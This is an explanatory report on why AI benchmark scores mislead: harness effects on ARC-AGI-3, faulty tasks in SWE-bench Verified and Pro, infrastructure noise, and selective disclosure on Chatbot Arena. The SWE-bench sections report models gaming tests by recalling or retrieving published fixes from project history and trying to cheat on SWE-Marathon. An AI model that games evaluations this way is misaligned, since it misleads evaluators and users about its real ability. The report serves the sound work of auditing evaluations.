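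The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games, on which Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness. The two scores came from different harnesses and different games, so comparing them couldn't establish which model was better.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed, but that it was acceptable to use general settings available to all users of the API (the interface through which outside software uses a model). He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

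By September, ARC Prize had two official setups. Its *Standard* harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The *Provider Adapter* also uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, so the 99.9% is an outside tester's result, even though it relied on OpenAI's software.

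### Astra's results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
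| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter, and for less money, at every setting. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points more with the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to keep reconstructing what it had already worked out.

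Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard score depends partly on where a model writes its reasoning.

In these figures, the choice of harness affected the score more than the choice of model. Astra's two headline scores are 37.2 points apart (99.9 − 62.7). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's Standard score as 30.16%, so Astra led Opus 5 by 32.5 points in the Standard harness.

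The headline scores also mix effort settings. Astra's 62.7% comes from "max" and its 99.9% from "high", while Opus 5 ran only at "high". If all three scores come from "high", the harness effect grows to 45.1 points and Astra's lead shrinks to 24.6, though the two companies' "high" settings may not be equivalent. With only 55 games, the standard error on Astra's Standard scores could be as large as 6.5 or 7 points. Astra's lead and the harness effect are both too large to be due to chance, but it is less certain that the harness effect is larger.

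The human comparison also depends on the harness. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt says Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". That figure comes from a run with the adapter, in which Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize says frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so Astra's lower Standard score probably reflects games it failed to work out more than inefficient play. ARC Prize also says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games are closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

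The adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness but still far more expensive than human players. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Which harness supports which claim

Three months before Astra's launch, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends that testers choose a harness according to the claim they want to support. Testers who want to show that a system can do something should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To show that one system outperforms another, they should run a controlled comparison, in either one shared harness or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. If each system runs in a different optimised setup, the report should say so.

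The guidance gives GPT-5.5 as an example of a model whose ability a standard harness can understate. On OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, GPT-5.5 does better when the harness uses compaction to preserve relevant information over a long task. A larger token budget can also improve results. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on its own cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under that harness and budget, since it doesn't show the most the model can do.

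OpenAI cites the research organisation METR's testing as an example of a suitable shared setup. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for the models it compares, and it re-evaluated models when it changed its testing software. ARC Prize has been less consistent. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize changed its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, but didn't retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore aren't strictly comparable, even though both come from the official harness.

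OpenAI also asks evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" when testing the capabilities of its models. They may use other harnesses too, but OpenAI wants at least a baseline run in the one users are likely to rely on. This seems reasonable for estimating what an OpenAI model can do. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. Anyone can inspect that software, but OpenAI makes it, and OpenAI observes that commercial developers optimise harnesses for each model's "features and quirks". A rival's model might do worse in Codex simply because its developer trained it to work differently.

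Under OpenAI's guidance, Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, while its 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with OpenAI's software. The most widespread comparison fits neither use. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement on the same harness was 54.9 points rather than 92.1.

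### The case for each harness

ARC Prize's main argument for the Standard harness is that it provides everything a player needs to solve the games, and that a future AGI should be able to solve them with nothing more. Because every provider uses the same interface, a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models.

But a shared harness isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so discarding the reasoning removes something they depend on. In July, people also disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older kind of API that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the shared setup favoured Anthropic.

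Another argument for the adapter is that the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Deleting a model's reasoning after each move imposes a handicap that the human testers didn't have, so the Standard score is a poor measure of how close Astra is to human performance.

But a score with the adapter measures the model and the surrounding software together, and ARC Prize can't see the reasoning state the software preserves. It is also hard to say how much help is too much. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding paths, fighting and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

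The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* cites step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first added to GPT-3 from outside and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. The paper expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. A feature that testers now exclude as outside help may therefore become part of the model later.

### Reporting every model under both

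In September, ARC Prize said it would report both kinds of score from then on. Opus 5, which it had tested in July, then had no adapter score to compare with Astra's. At least one rival has since run with its own adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the technology site Paktechstan, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness.

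Faisal also gives a Standard score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists it at 97.72%, which is so much higher that it presumably comes from an adapter. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi quotes ARC Prize's November announcement of 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100.0% with the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumed adapter) |
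| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Standard scores for Fable 5.2 and Argon come only from Faisal's article. His figures for GPT-6.2 Astra match ARC Prize's announcement, and his adapter score for Argon matches ARC Prize's results table, which makes his other figures more credible.

Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so the ranking depends on which score is reported. Neither lead is conclusive on 55 games. Fable's lead is 10.9 points, but the margin of error on that difference could be as large as 16. Astra's lead is only 2.3 points.

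The two scores are more informative about Argon, which trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20.5 points in the Standard harness but by only 2.5 with an adapter. A company that uses Google's own software would see little difference between the two models on games like these, while one that builds its own simple harness might see a large difference. All five models solve nearly everything with an adapter, so the Standard harness may now mostly measure how well a model keeps notes.

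Reporting both scores therefore seems better than choosing one, provided that readers compare scores only within a column. But running both tests is more expensive. The two GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $28,300 in total, including $24,200 for the Standard harness. The adapter column also still isn't a controlled comparison, because each provider's software is different.

The adapter column can no longer measure much improvement in ability because its scores are so close to 100%, but it can still show lower costs. GPT-6 Astra's best adapter run cost $18,817. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.0% for about $4,100, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for about $1,500.

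## A shared test with faulty questions: SWE-bench

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed because of the software around the model. Faulty questions can also make a shared benchmark misleading. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a family of programming tests that developers have used since 2023 to compare their models. OpenAI audited two versions in 2026 and stopped recommending both.

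### How a bug report becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original benchmark, built from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report problems there (*issues*), and programmers propose changes that fix them (*pull requests*), often with tests to check the fix. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

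The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own change. It never sees the tests. The grading software applies the change and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to check that the problem is gone. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The change has to pass all of them. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

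This method's weakness is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported issue is that the software ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test requires a deprecation warning in exact words that the programmers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see, so a model that only makes the setting work fails the task.

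SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one. It dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3%, and selected 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new version, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI warned even then that some of the tasks were probably in models' training data, since the code was public.

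SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder than Verified and less likely to appear in models' training data. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines, while the average solution in Pro changes 107 lines in four files. Pro has 1,865 tasks: 731 public, 858 held out, and 276 from the private code of start-ups. The public projects have licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. The researchers expected these licences to deter AI companies from training on the projects.

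Deng and colleagues also gave models a list of requirements and, where needed, the names used in the tests. Without this help, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

### The audit of Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, began with a slowdown. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It took the 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

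- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct answers cause failures, so they will be far more common in this group than among the other 362 problems. OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 are faulty. The unaudited problems may add to that share. Their tests can't reject every correct answer, because o3 passed them consistently, but some may accept wrong ones.

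If none of the 82 tasks could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which isn't specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

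To look for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish how many each had memorised, so the results don't show which developer gained most.

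### The audit of Pro

OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement, then retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified, but it would miss any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

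The faults were much the same as before. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two. Some tests also accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

OpenAI notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but this overstates how much the models improved. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' score for GPT-5 at medium effort, in a run limited to 50 turns and $2. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with those limits but 41.8% in the paper's main results, where the best model reached 43.6%. The 80.3% matches a vendor-reported score that Wombatech lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The increase is therefore measured from a low-budget run by the benchmark's makers to what was probably a developer's own best run.

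The 80.3% is also suspiciously high. If the tests wrongly reject correct answers in roughly a quarter of the tasks, even a model that solves every task correctly should score only around 75%. To score higher, it has to guess what the tests require, recall the original fix or look it up.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-software company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The model's score fell sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. But the 63% doesn't measure how much cheating inflated the score, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix.

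Some models tried to exploit the loophole more often than others. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from the project's history in 25% of trials, Opus 4.7 in 18%, Gemini models in about 1% and GPT models in none. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the talk didn't include the number of trials.

### How faulty tasks change a ranking

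Suppose the invented models Alder and Birch take a test of 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. On the sound tasks, Alder solves 64 (80%) and Birch solves 56 (70%). Their totals depend on what happens in the other 20:

| The other 20 tasks | Alder | Birch | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody repairs them, and each model does as well as on the rest | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| The tests reject every correct answer | 64 | 56 | +8 |
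| Only memorised fixes pass; Alder knows 2 and Birch knows 12 | 66 | 68 | −2 |

Tests that reject everyone's answers squeeze the gap, while tests that reward memory can reverse it. In general,

measured gap = (1 − f) × d + f × m

where f is the share of faulty tasks, d is the gap on the sound tasks and m is the gap on the faulty ones. The last row is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2. To overcome a true lead of 10 points, Birch has to pass at least nine more of the faulty tasks than Alder. Against a true lead of 2 points, two more are enough. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so faulty tasks can easily change which one comes first.

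Faulty questions may have less effect on the ranking as a whole. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line. When they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents (combinations of a model and a harness) rose by up to 12 points. But the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. With 19 agents, that is a typical shift of one or two places. A buyer could therefore have relied on the faulty test to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to choose between the top two.

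### The computer that runs the test

Even with sound tasks, a programming score depends on the machine used to run them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded those amounts, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

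Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks in the same harness under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, more than chance would explain (p < 0.01).

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4, so the extra resources helped the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing large software packages. With a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the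 solution, while a model that does the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from models that use few resources to models that use heavy tools, even if every model gets the same machine. Anthropic saw the effect in several of its own models but hadn't tested rivals' models rigorously. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the RAM raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the testers document and match their setups. This rule of thumb would apply to many of the leads in launch tables.

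### Competitors as auditors

OpenAI helped create Verified and later retired it. It also recommended Pro, then retracted the recommendation. Because OpenAI sells models that compete on these tests, it has an incentive to look for faults in the ones where its models are behind. If Wombatech's attribution is right, a model from its rival Anthropic held the top reported score on Pro when OpenAI withdrew its support.

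But outsiders can check the findings. The Verified tasks and Pro's public tasks are open, so anyone can read a task's instructions, run its tests and see whether the tests require something the instructions omit. Others had already found similar faults. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken* reports that a few weeks before OpenAI's audit, Faros had found working solutions that Pro's tests rejected. VentureBeat reports that the data company Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the Pro trials it reviewed, though Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark. OpenAI also published evidence against itself, reporting that it first noticed the contamination in its own GPT-5.2.

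On balance, the faults are real, but checking them doesn't show whether OpenAI searched as hard for faults in tests on which it was winning. OpenAI's choice of problems also matters, because deleting only the 82 faulty problems from Verified would remove problems that an OpenAI model had trouble with and leave in any that only its rivals failed.

An organisation with less of a conflict of interest can at least run the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the setup and hardware used by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. CAIS validated its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. This removes differences in setup, but the faulty tasks remain.

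### What has replaced them

Developers haven't agreed on a single successor. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra used Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, which tackle different faults.

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 team maintains the test like software. They fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including two whose solutions had become public. They also gave every task eight hours and set the computing resources using Anthropic's method, so that limits rarely affect the result. When they change the tasks or the resources, the first digit of the version number goes up and testers have to rerun every model. If only the grading changes, the second digit goes up and testers can regrade the old answers. Rival developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, helped pay for the leaderboard runs, and the researcher who wrote Anthropic's study ran the calibration. Anyone can follow how the team handles reported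 faults.

DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, takes its tasks from 91 projects, and AI Engineer reports that version 1.1 added safeguards against models recovering fixes from a project's history. In May 2026, the leading models' scores were much further apart on DeepSWE than on Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat. Better grading may partly explain the wider gaps, but the tasks also differ, so the gaps don't prove that Pro understated the differences between models.

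Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* addresses both tests that pass wrong solutions and tests that fail correct ones. The benchmark also grades code quality, because human maintainers would often reject changes that pass the older benchmarks. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it too has a commercial interest in the results.

Other researchers have made the tasks much longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks that take an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. Reviewers attacked its tests to find shortcuts, but models still tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Each task is worth 5 percentage points, so the test is a poor way to distinguish close rivals.

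Developers still use SWE-bench Pro, with repairs. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, used a modified test environment that stops models from finding the answers in the project's history. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a corrected edition on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower with safeguards against cheating than without them. A SWE-bench Pro score therefore means little unless the developer also reports which safeguards were on.

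None of these measures stops future models from being trained on public tasks. Unpublished tasks, such as Pro's held-out set or the US government's coding test, offer better protection, but outsiders can't audit them as they audited Verified and Pro.

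## Ranking models by users' votes: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions, unlike SWE-bench, which reuses the same tasks for years, so models can learn the answers. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) described it as one of the field's most influential leaderboards and said that billions of dollars of investment depended on its scores.

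### From votes to ratings

The site reveals the models' names as soon as the user has voted. Arena counts only votes cast before the names appear, according to its *FAQ*, so a famous name can't directly sway the result.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a positive strength π and assumes that

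P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Under this formula, odds multiply, so if the invented model Alder beats Birch by 2 to 1, and Birch beats Cedar by 3 to 2, then Alder should beat Cedar by 3 to 1, even if no user has compared the two. The method needs a chain of comparisons linking all the models, and it assumes that a model's strength doesn't depend on the opponent or the question.

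Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published Arena's general text ranking for 16–22 November 2026. These are eight of the top ten:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
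| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

First-placed Carbon leads tenth-placed Opus 4.7 by 26 points. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)) = 0.537, so users should prefer Carbon in about 54% of votes between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

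The figures after the ± signs are confidence intervals, or margins of error due to the limited number of votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin on Carbon's lead over Opus 4.7 is √(10² + 4²), or about 11 points, so the lead is probably between 15 and 37 points. A lead of that size means winning 52% to 55% of votes. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon also has a margin of 11, so those two could easily be in the wrong order.

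For a model in close contests, the 95% margin of error is roughly 680/√n points, where n is the model's number of votes. Carbon's 4,262 votes give a margin of 10.4 points, which matches the published figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. New models have few votes, so their ratings are the least certain.

### Llama 4's second place

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in early April 2025. Its launch post, quoted by Willison, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, but the version people could download was different from the experimental one.

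*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that testers soon noticed Maverick seemed better on the leaderboard than anywhere else. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with the questions, answers and votes. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted for length and formatting. Arena also added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

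The low rank probably makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that score differences on the list were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the model 15th of 101 at its release on Epoch's index, which combines benchmark scores.

In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called the experimental version "chat optimized" and said Meta tries "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on early problems in the services running the model.

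*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) reports that Arena's rules didn't forbid customised versions. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name but didn't explain that the score didn't apply to the public model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and promised to update its policy. Meta had in effect compared a model that nobody could download with products that rivals were already offering.

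### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

At the end of that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025.

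In that sample, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. A provider could test many variants and publish the score of only one, a practice known as *selective disclosure*.

The researchers couldn't see the private variants' final scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Meta may also have tested the 27 variants for several purposes. The count shows that Meta could have chosen among many scores, but not that it picked the luckiest of the 27.

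Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more user data than others. They estimated each provider's share from the contests its models took part in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared 29.7%. Several policies contributed:

- Arena showed some models much more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the most any model from the start-up Reka reached was 3.3%.
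- Each private variant collects more questions. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- Companies that run their own models see every question sent to them. Developers whose models run on somebody else's service could request only 20% of the data involving their models.
- Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference.

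Retiring models can also distort the ratings of those that remain. If users later ask different kinds of questions, a retired model's old results no longer reflect how it would perform now. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed how the other three ranked. The simulation used made-up win rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens on the real leaderboard.

To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. The researchers then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

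| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled while general knowledge didn't improve, which suggests that the models got better at Arena's kind of question in particular. But the experiment didn't involve human voters. ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a model trained specifically on such questions might do better with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters.

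### How much the best of 27 scores exaggerates

Suppose a company tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of μ. Each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the company publishes only the highest, that score will on average be

E[best] = μ + m_N × σ

where m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

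For 27 variants, the chance that every error stays below z standard deviations is Φ(z)^27, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single one does. This reaches one half at z = 1.95. The average maximum is slightly higher because the largest error is occasionally very large:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 σ |
| 10 | 1.54 σ |
| 27 | 2.00 σ |
| 50 | 2.25 σ |

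A rating with a margin of ±10 has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the highest of 27 such ratings would be about 10 points too high. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes, but on the November list, 10 extra points would lift a model from seventh place to a tie for third.

The excess is smaller if the errors are correlated, for instance because all the variants faced the same opponents and the same group of users. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess becomes

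m_N × σ × √(1 − ρ)

If the errors in the 27 variants' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 2.0 to 1.4 standard deviations. Choosing the highest score would gain nothing if the errors were identical.

Retesting the chosen variant also helps, because its luck in the first round of votes shouldn't carry over to new ones. A score based only on new votes therefore has no selection bias. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. With 3,000 old votes, 60% of the excess remains after 2,000 new votes and 10% after 27,000.

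In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 5, the best of 27 will score about 41 points above the average variant, and about 39 of those points will be real. New votes won't remove those 39 points, because voters do prefer that variant. But the advantage may not carry over if the company releases a different model from the one it tested, as Meta did. A fall of 30 places is probably too large to be due to luck alone.

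### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of the paper. It estimated the benefit of choosing among 50 variants at around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this benefit disappears as new votes come in. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible.

The paper's simulations had produced much larger gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. The objection is fair because the size of the gain depends directly on that spread.

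Singh and colleagues had also run a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but selective disclosure works by exploiting such noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, a gap slightly larger than chance would easily explain.

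The two sides' figures for open models' share of user data were close, despite their dispute. Arena complained that the paper put the share at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to nearly 39%. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does so to give users a better experience.

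They also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* already described anonymous tests of unreleased models, and Arena says it published its rules in March 2024. But Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that providers may test several variants, which suggests the old wording left this unclear. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they asked Arena in November 2024 why it was showing their model so rarely. Arena replied that any provider could take part, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including image models. The researchers say Cohere had tested none before it began experimenting for the paper.

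The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 still makes the paper's main claims, that the private testing was undisclosed and that the ranking is distorted. However, its abstract refers to Meta only as "one provider".

Both sides had commercial interests in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose latest model was 19th on the leaderboard at the time, according to The Logic. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and LMArena announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026.

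### What the rules allow now

Arena's rules now address the Llama 4 problem fairly directly. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before releasing a model to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The company must make the model public within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

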